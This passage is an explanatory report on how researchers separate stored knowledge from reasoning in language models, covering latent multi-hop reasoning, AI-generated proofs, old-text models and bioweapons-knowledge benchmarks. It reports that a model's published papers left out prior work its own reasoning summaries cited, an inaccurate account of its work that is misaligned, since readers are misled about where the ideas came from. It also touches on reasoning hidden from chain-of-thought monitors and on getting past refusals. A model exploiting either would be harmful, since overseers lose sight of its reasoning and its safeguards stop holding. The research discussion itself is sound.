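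Reinforcement learning adds few facts to a model, but it can make the model better at recalling the facts it has. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning improved scores on TriviaQA, PopQA and another test of factual questions, and that the gap between models with and without it narrowed as the number of attempts approached 256. The models without it had stored many of the answers but seldom produced them. Some of the gain in a before-and-after comparison therefore comes from better recall rather than better reasoning, unless the test requires little recall.

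### Quick answers and considered ones

Researchers can also change how long a model thinks without changing its weights. In *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, Yang, Gao and Wu (2025) gave 15 models the MMLU questions twice, once requiring a single-letter reply and once having the model reason in writing before it answered. They treat accuracy on the single-letter replies as a measure of knowledge, and the difference in accuracy when the model reasons first as the contribution of reasoning.

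Averaged over the models, reasoning added 19.0 points in mathematics, 11.5 in physics and 8.6 in chemistry. It made almost no difference in psychology and sociology, and it lowered scores by 1.4 points in history and 3.0 in political science. Reasoning can't supply a fact the model doesn't know, such as the date of a treaty, and it may lead the model to abandon a correct first guess.

Reasoning corrects some wrong answers but also makes some right ones wrong, and the average doesn't show these effects separately. The table gives accuracy in percent, the share of wrong fast answers that became right, and the share of right fast answers that became wrong.

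| Model | Fast | Slow | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 35.1 | 35.1 | 29.4 | 52.6 |
| Llama 8B | 60.3 | 65.7 | 40.0 | 17.3 |
| Llama 70B | 81.1 | 82.4 | 38.1 | 7.2 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 53.9 | 50.0 | 29.9 | 32.8 |
| Qwen 32B | 79.5 | 81.1 | 33.9 | 6.8 |
| QwQ 32B | 77.7 | 85.6 | 54.6 | 5.5 |

The smallest models corrected about 30% of their errors, roughly what they would by picking another option at random. Larger models corrected only slightly more, but they changed far fewer right answers to wrong ones. From the smallest Qwen model to the 32-billion-parameter one, the accuracy of fast answers rose by 25.6 points, while the gain from reasoning rose by only 5.4. Yang and colleagues conclude that size improves both knowledge and reasoning, but knowledge more.

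That conclusion depends partly on how they measure the gain from reasoning. Llama 70B gets 81% right immediately, so reasoning could add at most 19 points, while for Llama 1B it could add up to 65. The correction rate avoids this problem, and it also rises only modestly with size. But QwQ 32B, a reasoning model from the same developer as Qwen 32B and the same size, corrected 54.6% of its errors, compared with 33.9% for Qwen 32B, and its fast accuracy was slightly lower. Here, training in reasoning seems to have raised the correction rate more than extra size did.

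However, this method doesn't cleanly separate knowledge from reasoning. A model can do some reasoning without writing anything down, and the method counts that reasoning as knowledge. Calderon and colleagues found that thinking also helps a model remember, and the method counts that improvement in recall as reasoning.

### Scoring each step

*KNOWLEDGE or REASONING?* (2025) examines the written reasoning instead. The researchers used GPT-4o to divide each chain of thought into steps and scored them in two ways. The Knowledge Index is the share of steps that agree with facts retrieved from medical textbooks. Information Gain measures how much each step helps another model predict the right answer. The two scores can differ because a step can state a true but irrelevant fact, or a false one that still helps the model predict the right answer.

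One experiment tested whether training in mathematics and programming carries over to medicine. It compared the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B base model with a Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, mostly on mathematics and code. After both had trained on the same medical examples, the base model averaged 52.8% on five medical tests and the distilled model averaged 38.1%. These scores suggest that the distilled model reasoned about as usefully (its Information Gain was 2.25, against 2.35 for the base model) but got more of its facts wrong (its Knowledge Index was 56.5, against 63.4).

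The researchers treat the two models as sharing a starting point, but Yue and colleagues note that the R1 imitator was built from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version of Qwen2.5 specialized in mathematics. It may therefore have had less medical knowledge than the other model before it was trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. The experiment shows that skill in mathematics doesn't make up for missing medical knowledge, but it doesn't show that learning to reason about mathematics caused the deficit.

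Information Gain also has a flaw that is easy to miss. It is the average fall in perplexity over the t steps of an answer:

ΔI = (1/t) × Σ (PPL_{i−1} − PPL_i) = (PPL_0 − PPL_t) / t

The intermediate terms cancel, so the score is the total drop in perplexity divided by the number of steps. If the perplexity of the right answer falls from 9 to 3, a three-step answer scores 2 and a six-step answer scores 1, however good the individual steps are. The paper reports that training models to imitate worked examples lowered Information Gain by 38.9% on average, and interprets this as a loss of reasoning quality. It may mostly mean that the models' answers had more steps after training.

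Reinforcement learning raised the Knowledge Index, even though its training data contained only questions and final answers. In one case, a patient had lost hearing after chemotherapy. The model trained only on examples blamed carboplatin and gave the wrong mechanism for it, while the version with added reinforcement learning correctly chose cisplatin. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning taught the model to avoid lines of thought containing false facts rather than supplying new facts. This agrees with the recall results in *Beyond Reasoning*.

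### The starting model's share

All these designs keep stored knowledge roughly fixed and attribute any change in performance to reasoning. They leave out the contribution of pretraining, which can determine how much a model gains from further training. Mao and colleagues started with two versions of OLMo 2 from different points in its development, both of which solved 3.5% of the study's arithmetic problems. After the same reinforcement learning with correct rewards, the best run from one version reached 8.5% and the best run from the other 55%.

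Measured by scores before and after, reinforcement learning added 5 points in one case and more than 50 in the other. As in the gas problem, the extra 46.5 points depended on both the later pretraining and the reinforcement learning. Leading developers change both from one model to the next, so we can't use the gain after reinforcement learning to work out how much of a new model's progress came from reasoning alone.

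## Joining two known facts without writing anything down

A model can do some reasoning before it writes its first word, so the immediate answers that Yang, Gao and Wu treated as a measure of its knowledge may also reflect reasoning. Researchers measure this unwritten reasoning with questions such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" The inventor Nikola Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. The model has to name the element immediately, without writing "86" first.

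Researchers can also ask for each fact separately. If a model correctly gives Tesla's age at death and names radon as element 86, but gets the combined question wrong, the error comes from failing to join the two facts, not from missing knowledge.

A right answer is harder to interpret, because the model may have taken a shortcut. For example, it might answer "Who is the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*?" without ever identifying John Lennon, because many web pages mention the song and Yoko Ono together. Few pages mention radon and Tesla's death together, so the question about Tesla is a better test.

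Writing down the intermediate answer makes these questions much easier. A model processes text through its layers in one direction. If it writes "86", it can read the number back in at the first layer and then look up the element. Otherwise, it has to find 86 partway through its layers and look up the element in those that remain.

### Invented facts

In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) ruled out most shortcuts by training four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on 693 pairs of invented facts. In one pair, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. For 450 pairs, the training also included the combined question (where was Russ's spouse born?) and its answer, so that the models could learn how to join facts. The researchers then tested the models on combined questions about the other 243 pairs.

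The models learned the individual facts and could usually combine them in writing, but without writing they did no better than chance. The researchers could inspect the probabilities that two of the models gave to each answer, and both gave the right city about the same probability as a city picked at random from the other answers.

One possible reason is that a model stores the two facts in the wrong order, with the second too low in the network to use. But that should happen only about half the time, and forcing the facts into the right order didn't help. Neither did training the model to identify Hay internally on the way to the answer.

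The models did better when both facts appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. The same-document result may partly reflect a shortcut, since a model that reads about Russ and Showing together can learn to link them directly.

Joining an invented fact to a real one gives stronger evidence of reasoning. Llama 3 8B was taught, for instance, that a fictional person's favourite programming language was Scala, and then had to name the creator of that person's favourite language. It had learned in pretraining that Martin Odersky created Scala, but no document linked Odersky to the fictional person. The model could recall over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, and it answered roughly 20% of the combined questions correctly. So it joined about 30% of the pairs for which it could recall both facts (0.20 / 0.65 ≈ 0.31), or somewhat fewer if some correct answers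 were guesses.

Balesni and colleagues warn that these tests can overstate or understate a model's ability to combine facts. When a model does well on real facts, those facts may have appeared together in its training data. When it fails on invented facts, it may fail only because the experiment is so unlike normal training.

Experiments with small models suggest why a real second fact helps. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-layer model from scratch on symbols that stood for things and relations. It could join a new pair of facts only if the second fact had already served as the second step of another question in training. Their explanation is that the lower layers look up a standalone fact and the upper layers pass the answer on, so the upper layers never learn to look it up. When they ran the data through the same layers twice,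 the model could use the same lookup both times and learned to join every kind of pair they tested.

The creator of Scala had presumably appeared many times in ordinary text as the second step in joining two facts, but Hay's birthplace never had. This difference would explain Llama's mixed results, though the experiment with symbols doesn't test it directly.

*Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (Karmim, Martí and colleagues, 2026) found a similar limit in small models trained on ordinary sentences about 100,000 invented people. The models recalled 97% of the single facts but answered only about 1% of the combined questions correctly. The researchers then added sentences to pretraining that joined facts about some of the people. Accuracy on those people rose to as much as 78%, but accuracy on everyone else stayed at 1–2%. The researchers conclude that the models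 had learned associations about particular people, not a general way of joining facts. This suggests that even the 78% accuracy came more from stored knowledge than from reasoning.

### Real facts that nobody connects

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt tested much larger models on real facts, and tried to prevent shortcuts by pairing facts that people have no reason to mention together. The questions draw on ages at death, atomic numbers, the order in which US states joined the union, and the winners of Nobel Prizes and Oscars. Always guessing the most common answer would succeed less than 5% of the time. Greenblatt also avoided phrases that work almost as names, such as "the 17th US president", which appears next to "Andrew Johnson" so often that asking when the 17th US president was born hardly requires two steps.

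One three-step question asks on what day of the month the winner of the Nobel Prize in Literature was born, where the prize year is 1900 plus the atomic number of lanthanum. Lanthanum is element 57, and Albert Camus, who won in 1957, was born on 7 November. Google's Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 7.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers with and without "filler", here the numbers 1 to 300 placed after the question.

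| Model | Two steps, no filler | Two steps, filler | Three steps, no filler | Three steps, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 17 | 31 | 5 | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46 | 60 | 18 | 34 |

GPT-4, a model from 2023, answered only 9.7% of two-step questions and 3.9% of three-step questions correctly. Progress wasn't steady, since Claude Opus 4 did better than the newer Opus 4.5. The Gemini figures are slightly less certain because Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns off its reasoning, so Greenblatt had to start its answers for it and mark any reply that included reasoning as wrong.

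Filler contains no information about the answer, but its extra tokens let the model do more computation before it replies. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) describes a similar effect with single facts, where written reasoning helps a model recall them partly by adding computation, regardless of its content. Some of the gain from filler may therefore come from better recall.

If Gemini had a 60% chance of making each join, independently of the others, it would get 36% of the three-step questions right (0.6²), close to the actual 34%. It would also get about 22% of the four-step questions right (0.6³), but every model scored at or near chance on those. The models may run out of layers, though the four-step questions may also be harder for other reasons.

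Greenblatt also checked whether missing knowledge could explain the failures. Claude Opus 4.5 correctly answered 99.7% of the single steps and, when it could reason in writing, 96.8% of the combined questions. In another version, the prompt included tables of all the facts, so the model needed no stored knowledge. When the prompt repeated the question and the tables, Opus 4.5 correctly answered all the two-step and three-step questions and over 75% of the four-step ones without writing anything down.

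These results don't fit the formula from the gas problem, score = k × r. Opus 4.5 could recall nearly all the facts (k ≈ 1) and follow a chain through facts it was given (r ≈ 1), so it should have scored close to 100%, but its two-step score was lower than Opus 4's 31%. The tables make the task easier because the model only has to match identical text. It also seems harder for a model to retrieve a fact from a cue it has just worked out than from one in the question.

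How well a model has learned a fact may also matter. On questions about facts that Greenblatt thought were more prominent, Opus 4's two-step score rose from 31% to 52%. Gemini's fell from 60% to 53%, possibly because it had learned the award winners in the full set unusually well. A newer model could therefore get better at these questions just by having learned the same facts more thoroughly.

Models are much better at recalling several separate facts than at recalling facts in sequence, where each lookup depends on the one before. In January 2023, the researcher Leo Gao asked whether any language model would, by 2026, be able to add uranium's atomic number to the age at which the mathematician Euler died (92 + 76 = 168) without written steps. Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4.5 both got this right in all 128 attempts. On a larger set of similar sums, they scored 89% and 86%. When they had to name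 the element whose atomic number equalled such a sum, which requires another lookup after the addition, they scored 36% and 7%.

### Unwritten reasoning in human minutes

Trivia chains are a narrow test. Ward, Gould, Woodruff and colleagues, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), gave 14 models questions from 43 benchmarks, including mathematics, coding and factual recall, and prevented them from writing out any reasoning. They express the results as a time horizon, which is how long people typically need for questions that the model gets right half the time. The chance of success follows a curve that we can write as

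P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^s)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the model's time horizon and s is the steepness of the curve. If s were 1, a model with a horizon of 3 minutes would answer 75% of one-minute questions correctly and 23% of ten-minute ones.

GPT-5.5, the newest model in the study, had a horizon of about 3 minutes. The horizon has doubled about every 373 days since 2019, with a 95% confidence interval of 167 to 691 days. METR, an organization that tests AI models, had earlier found that the horizon doubled every 182 days on software tasks where models could reason in writing. At those rates, the horizon would grow about 4-fold in two years without written reasoning and about 16-fold with it. The two trends diverge after GPT-4, and Ward and colleagues conclude that most gains in ability since then have come from written reasoning. The comparison is loose because the two studies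 used different tasks.

Readers objected that many of the human times are estimates by Claude Opus 4.7, not measurements. Using only measured times gives a similar doubling time of 349 days, but the confidence interval widens to between 166 days and more than five years. Readers also objected that only one benchmark in the main analysis had questions that take people over half an hour, which makes its forecast of a 25-minute horizon by 2030 hard to trust. The researchers replied that the trend hardly changed when they added longer tasks or left out any single benchmark.

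One reader objected that if 10 of 32 benchmarks asked for baseball players' birthdays, a model that had memorized them would seem to have a much longer time horizon, although it reasoned no better. Ward and colleagues accept that some of their questions test recall, and say the result tracks reasoning "well, but imperfectly".

The problem also arises outside trivia. A person might need three minutes to find that 9,991 is 97 × 103, while a model may have stored the answer. Human working time therefore doesn't show how the model reached it.

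### The link to pretraining

Unwritten reasoning improves along with pretraining. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, by Jeffrey Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), found that models reason better without written steps when their base models have lower perplexity, meaning that they predict text better. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, by the pseudonymous draganover (2026), collects further evidence for this link. Some changes to a model's architecture also help. Draganover mentions a report that GPT-6 Astra reuses its layers in a loop, much as Zhang and colleagues' small model did.

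Pretraining can teach a model to reason as well as store facts, because both help it predict text. Suppose a training document says "Tesla's age at death was the atomic number of", and the next word is "radon". Unless the model has seen the sentence before, predicting that word requires it to combine two facts, that Tesla died at 86 and that radon's atomic number is 86, without making notes. Pretraining therefore directly rewards unwritten reasoning, although a model may need many such examples to learn a general method.

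The link doesn't show how much of each pretraining improvement is better reasoning. Larger models usually have lower perplexity, but they also have more layers and more stored facts, and any of these could help them answer the combined questions.

Progress in pretraining has recently sped up. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the perplexity of 13 OpenAI models on internal code that the company had kept out of their training. According to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), the logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, roughly seven times as fast. Memorizing that code can't explain the fall, but better knowledge of programming in general might explain part of it.

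If unwritten reasoning has also sped up, the yearly doubling that Ward and colleagues measured may already be out of date, because GPT-5.5 came out soon after the change. Immediate answers would then measure stored knowledge less well with each new generation of models, since more of those answers would depend on unwritten reasoning.

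## New proofs and models trained only on old text

A model can't recall the answer to a problem that nobody has solved, so new proofs are useful evidence about reasoning. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers by an internal model on 372 open problems in mathematics and related fields.

A new proof still draws on old knowledge, to varying degrees. Sometimes a supposedly open problem is already answered in a paper that few people have read, and a model that finds the answer there is recalling it. A model may instead recombine published methods by using them where nobody had before, or it may invent a method that isn't in the literature.

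### A new code for unique games

The release includes a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. In a unique game, each of many variables takes one of k values, and each rule links two variables so that the value of one determines the value of the other. For example, suppose the values are 0, 1 and 2, with 2 + 1 wrapping around to 0, and the rules are B = A + 1, C = B + 1 and A = C + 1. Starting with A = 0 gives B = 1, C = 2 and A = 0 again, so all three rules hold. If the last rule is A = C + 2 instead, A comes back one step higher than it started, whatever its starting value, so at most two of the rules can hold.

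When a perfect solution exists, it is easy to find by trying each value for one variable and following the rules. The conjecture concerns games that are almost solvable. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of part of the release, gives the exact result. For any ε and δ between 0 and 1/2, a fast procedure turns any 3SAT problem (a standard type of hard logic puzzle) into a unique game with a fixed number of values. If the 3SAT problem has a solution, some assignment satisfies at least a fraction 1 − ε of the game's rules; otherwise, no assignment satisfies more than a fraction δ. With ε = δ = 0.01, a program that could quickly tell a 99% solvable game from a 1% solvable one could also solve 3SAT quickly, which most computer scientists think is impossible.

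The conjecture matters because it implies that many optimization problems are hard to approximate even slightly better than a standard method does (Aaronson, 2026, *The Mathocalypse*). One example is Max-Cut, the problem of splitting a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. The standard method guarantees about 88% of the maximum number of links, and if the conjecture is true, no fast method can guarantee more unless 3SAT is easy too.

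Proofs of this kind usually write each value as a long code and test the code at random places. The test must almost always accept valid codes and often catch invalid ones. In *What the Machine Invented*, a survey of 38 of the 372 problems, Xie (2026) describes the new code as a map from a large space of binary strings to a much smaller set of values. The proof adds a special kind of random noise to the strings. This noise rarely changes the value a string represents, but given any sufficiently large and varied set of parity checks (each of which tests whether some chosen bits add up to an odd number), it changes the result of at least one at least an eighth of the time. Valid codes therefore pass the test, and invalid ones are so constrained that an existing theorem by Khot, Minzer and Safra can handle them.

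In 2018, Barak, Kothari and Steurer proposed more complicated tests for the same purpose but couldn't combine them with the rest of a proof. The model kept the simple test and changed the noise. Xie grades the code as new and most of the remaining proof as a reuse of published results, including Håstad's work on linear equations and Dinur and Steurer's method for making hard games harder.

A computer has checked the proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematical arguments. The Lean version has 475 files and also proves the main older theorems from scratch, so the result doesn't depend on trusting them.

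Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, read the paper the night it was released. In messages that Aaronson published, she called the construction a "completely new bizarre code" and said it was neither of the two codes specialists would have expected. She also found the paper almost impossible to read without AI help, and complained that it didn't discuss why the earlier work it cited could be used despite known impossibility results. She still suspects that a more natural proof exists.

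This was a first reaction, but it agrees with Xie's grading. The strangeness is also some evidence of invention, because a model adapting a published construction would probably have produced something an expert could recognise. The proof's central idea therefore seems to be new, while the rest seems to recombine known ideas.

### Borrowed theorems

OpenAI's refutation of the unit-distance conjecture, announced on May 20, 2026, relied more on existing ideas. In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than n. An internal OpenAI model found a counterexample. Quanta Magazine (2026) calls the result the first historically significant proof by an AI model, and describes it as innovative because it used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics.

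Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at MIT, made a similar assessment, according to *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a Chinese summary of an article in *Nature*. He considered the result real conceptual progress because the model had introduced some small new abstractions instead of searching by brute force. But it had still combined ideas already in the mathematical literature.

One proof in the October release has a borrowed part that is easy to identify. The model proved that Thompson's group F is not amenable, which roughly means that there is no fair way to take averages over it. The proof assumes the opposite and assigns each element of a large piece of the group a point in an infinite-dimensional ball, found by averaging the points of related elements and applying a certain map. Fair averaging would force some of these averages to agree, and that would require a point that the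 map hardly moves. The borrowed part is the map, which comes from a 1983 theorem by Benyamini and Sternfeld. It moves every point by at least some minimum distance, which contradicts the assumption that F is amenable.

Benyamini and Sternfeld weren't writing about groups, and Xie found no earlier use of their theorem for this purpose. The survey grades the proof as a new use of a known tool, leaning towards new. It grades a construction of fluid flows that can carry out any computation as incremental, at the lower end of the scale, because the construction mostly combines three known techniques.

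These grades are rough. An AI system did the first reading of each proof and searched for precedents, and "new" means only that it found none. The search also found earlier work that the papers draw on without acknowledging it. A paper on fast-moving charged particles uses an idea related to work by Cheverry and Ibrahim. The paper never mentions them, although the model's reasoning summary cites them six times. The proof of a faster limit for matrix multiplication, which Xie also grades as new, follows a template from a 2026 paper by Alman and Li without citing it. So the papers on their own make the model look more inventive than it was. OpenAI published reasoning summaries, which can reveal such omissions, for only ten of the results.

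### How much the literature helped

Broad knowledge clearly contributed to these successes. The Unique Games proof needs theorems from several lines of research, and the proof about Thompson's group needs one that few group theorists would have thought of. *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (Turturean, 2026) describes a system in which instances of an unreleased Anthropic model explicitly divided the work of searching for existing ideas, proposing new ones, and combining and testing them. They proved a well-known conjecture about the limits of quantum computers, and Lean has checked that proof too.

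It is much less clear that knowledge explains why models started to succeed in 2026. Most of the borrowed theorems are years or decades old, so earlier models had probably read about them and still couldn't produce these proofs. As in the gas problem, this proof needs both knowledge and reasoning, because the model has to know the 1983 theorem and notice that a fact about maps bears on a question about groups. Since the theorem was available all along, better reasoning seems the likelier explanation for the change. But newer models may also have learned obscure papers more thoroughly, and developers now let models work for longer. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

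Giving two generations of models the same problem, with the relevant theorems in the prompt, would separate knowledge from reasoning more cleanly. If the older model still failed, missing knowledge couldn't be the reason.

### The problems that stayed open

Developers mostly publish their successes, which makes it hard to tell how often models fail. In August, OpenAI released solutions to ten problems and reported spending less than $2,000 on each. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that the company hadn't disclosed how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success.

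OpenAI disclosed more in October. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems, so the 372 in the release are about 9% of those attempted. OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as fully solved, which lowers the success rate to roughly 6% (0.63 × 372 / 4,000). That is still very high for problems of this standard. Within four days of the release, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14.

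The other 3,600 or so attempts would be very informative. If the model failed mostly on problems for which no suitable tools exist, its successes would depend more on recombining known tools than the Unique Games proof suggests. If it failed just as often when the tools were available, its reasoning would be the limit. Xie's sample can't be used to distinguish these cases either, because it contains only successes and favours famous problems.

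When an outside group chooses the problems in advance, anyone can count the failures. First Proof, a challenge from early 2026, used a small set of ten research problems that its organizers had already solved. *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presents OpenAI's attempts at all ten. The company thought at least five were probably right. It had initially been confident in another but no longer was.

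### Hassabis's 1911 test

At an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis suggested training a language model only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could come up with general relativity, Einstein's 1915 theory of gravity. Such a model could not have learned the theory from its training data. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, reports that Hassabis regards this "Einstein Test" as a way to recognize artificial general intelligence.

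A current model was trained on thousands of explanations of general relativity, so its ability to derive the theory shows very little about its reasoning. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes that a model told to behave as if its training had ended earlier still uses later knowledge, especially when the connection to the question is indirect. If the training text stops in 1911, the weights contain neither the theory nor the textbook methods that physicists developed afterwards.

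Training models only on old text has two further advantages over using open problems. The answers are already known, so researchers can set hundreds of later discoveries as problems and count every failure. They can also train successive types of model on the same old text, a comparison that ordinary model releases never allow. Any improvement would then have to come from something other than extra facts.

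If a model trained only on text up to 1911 arrived at general relativity, it would still be hard to say how much of the result came from recombining existing ideas. By then, Einstein had published the idea that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects, and mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces. A model could get some of the way by joining the two. Physicists could at least debate the question with access to all the training text.

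*LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) argues that a language model could plausibly prove theorems from Einstein's premises but is "structurally incapable" of the leap that produced those premises, because there was too little data to infer them from. The October proofs don't refute this. Someone else had already stated the Unique Games Conjecture precisely, and a new code is a means of proving it, whereas Einstein had to decide what needed explaining. But the model's reasoning summary shows that the conjecture came up as a step towards a different problem, so the model chose at least some of its own goals. "Structurally incapable" seems too strong for an argument that rests on one historical case.

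### Experiments with old libraries

Several groups have built models of this kind, all much smaller than the leading models. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900 and tried to get it to produce quantum mechanics and both theories of relativity. Hla gave it descriptions of observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and even the thought experiment about a lift that had helped Einstein. According to 张, the model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta, but it didn't develop the idea. Most of its attempts failed, and it usually imitated the style of old physics books.

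The largest such model with published details is probably talkie, which has 13 billion parameters. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026, *Introducing talkie*) trained it on about 260 billion tokens of English books, newspapers, journals, patents and court cases from before 1931. To check the cutoff, they measured the model's surprise at short descriptions of historical events. Surprise is −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gives to the text, so a phrase with a probability of 1/8 scores 3 bits and one with 1/1,024 scores 10. Boing Boing's *Talkie is an AI language model trained only on pre-1931 texts* quotes the developers as reporting that surprise increased after the cutoff, most clearly for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

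Some later knowledge still got into Talkie's training text, and the model could sometimes correctly answer questions about the 1950s. This can happen when a library misdates a document or a modern edition of an old book includes a modern introduction. Scanning can also add present-day facts, because the newest text-recognition programs are language models and may insert such facts when a page is smudged, so Talkie's developers used older software.

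*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) tests for leaks more directly by asking TypewriterLM and similar models about 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. A right answer about an event after the cutoff suggests a leak. For earlier events, the test can't show whether the model learned the answer from old text or from a later account that slipped into the data. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a modern model, helped choose the events and marked the answers, so the test is also biased towards events that people still write about.

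A cutoff can also remove too much, because some accounts of the years before it were written later. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) presents a classical Chinese model with a nominal cutoff of 1840 and tests it on histories of the years before and after. The model predicted the text gradually less well for later years, and the decline began before 1840. The court chronicles that make up most of the later training text stop in 1820, because officials didn't compile the next set until 1856, after the cutoff. Models without an 1840 cutoff also predicted text about later years less well, so the decline alone doesn't prove that the cutoff worked.

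For Hassabis's test, this delay could matter as much as leakage. People keep writing about a discovery for decades, so most writing about the physics of 1905 to 1911 dates from after 1911. A model with a 1911 cutoff would learn Newton's physics very well but the latest experiments, which it would need most, rather poorly. Einstein, by contrast, could read the journals closely and write to the people who published in them.

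The main obstacle is the amount of text. Olmo 3 trained on up to about 23 times as many tokens as talkie, and a 1911 library would be smaller than a 1930 one. Developers couldn't make up the difference with rephrased text or worked examples from modern models, because those would bring in later knowledge. Reinforcement learning might also add less than usual if the model rarely succeeded. Even with modern text, a model with 13 billion parameters and 260 billion training tokens wouldn't be expected to found a new branch of physics. The failures so far are therefore weak evidence about what the leading models could do with the same library.

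A later cutoff would ease the shortage of training text. For example, a developer could train a large model on text from before 2015 and test it on problems that people have solved since. The model would have far more text to learn from, including most of the theorems that the October proofs used. But the developer would have to pay for a full training run to get a model with little commercial use, and would also have to date web pages that their owners have since edited.

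## Biological weapons risk

Developers can also leave text out of training data for safety reasons. Several groups have tried to build models that never learn facts useful for making biological weapons. Leaving out these facts makes a model much safer if the main obstacle to making such a weapon is lack of information. It helps less if the model could work out the missing facts, or if the main obstacle is lack of laboratory skill.

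### What the tests measure

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is a public multiple-choice test about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan et al., 2024) describes a version with 4,157 questions that cost more than $200,000 to develop. To avoid publishing anything dangerous, the question writers removed sensitive material and asked about topics close to the hazardous ones.

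A model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge to help with an attack. But Li and colleagues point out that a model with a high score isn't necessarily dangerous, because it may be unable to reason from separate facts to a working plan. In terms of the gas problem, WMDP at best measures k and gives little information about r.

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is closer to laboratory work. Each question describes an experiment, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. According to TakeoverBench's web page *Biological weapons development*, the test covers practical knowledge that is hard to find by searching the web. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that experts scored 21.1% on the questions that don't need an image, which make up 107 of the 279. TakeoverBench lists Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, at 48%. The gap is large, though the two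 figures may cover different questions.

The model's lead may come partly from breadth of knowledge. A virologist usually works with a few viruses and methods, while a model is trained on text about many. A practical tip that appears in only a few documents is hard for a person to look up, but a large model may have stored it, just as large models store the founding year of Eliot, Maine. Troubleshooting can also require reasoning from a symptom back to its cause. A higher VCT score could therefore come from more stored tips or from better diagnosis.

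Some newer tests use similar questions on more worrying subjects. The Beam report includes the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which covers laboratory methods for pathogens that biosecurity experts selected for their potential use in weapons. Others use research tasks instead of questions. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic's report on the new model, lists separate automated tests for known and novel weapons, and those for novel weapons include modelling and designing RNA sequences. A model is less likely to have stored the answers to such tasks, so these tasks probably depend more on reasoning than WMDP does.

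### Right answers without the question

Multiple-choice scores can rise even if a model has learned nothing hazardous. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) found that always choosing the longest option scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions, compared with 25% for random guessing. Three models given only the options, without the questions, still chose correctly 50–55% of the time, and all three were right on 405 of the 1,273 questions. Independent successes would have produced only about 180 such overlaps (0.547 × 0.514 × 0.501 × 1,273), so the models were probably using many of the same clues.

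Some of those clues, such as length, have nothing to do with biology. Others require a little ordinary biology, but no dangerous knowledge. For example, if three options contradict a basic textbook, a model that knows the textbook can eliminate them without seeing the question.

The researchers also scored each option separately, by the probability the model assigned it as an answer, so that models could not compare the options. When models could compare them, Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, scored 61.0% on the full set of biology questions, against 52.8% for the researchers' own model. When they could not, both scored about 36%. Most of Gemma's lead may therefore reflect skill at choosing between options, though scoring them separately is a harsher test and could hide some knowledge.

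Ai2's BenchMIRT analysis, which inferred abilities from the answers of 100 models, also suggests that WMDP measures something broader than hazardous knowledge. WMDP scores had a correlation of −0.89 with the ability that Ai2 calls general reasoning. The correlation is negative because Ai2 counts a wrong answer or a refusal as the desired result. Models that did better on ordinary academic tests also gave more correct answers about hazardous topics. This doesn't show that they reasoned their way to those answers, since Ai2's general ability probably combines knowledge and reasoning. But a developer could make a model answer more WMDP questions correctly just by making it better at academic tests.

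Counting refusals as successes creates another problem, because a knowledgeable model that refuses looks the same as an ignorant one. Suppose one model knows 80% of the answers but refuses half the questions, while another knows 40% and never refuses. Without lucky guesses, both answer 40% of the questions correctly, but someone who gets past the first model's refusals can raise its share to 80%.

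Refusals probably didn't distort Ai2's results much, because WMDP scores had no significant correlation with safety, the ability most closely associated with resisting harmful requests. Refusals could distort scores more for recent commercial models with strict safeguards. A developer can avoid this by testing a version without safeguards, which Anthropic calls "helpful-only".

### Filtering out the knowledge

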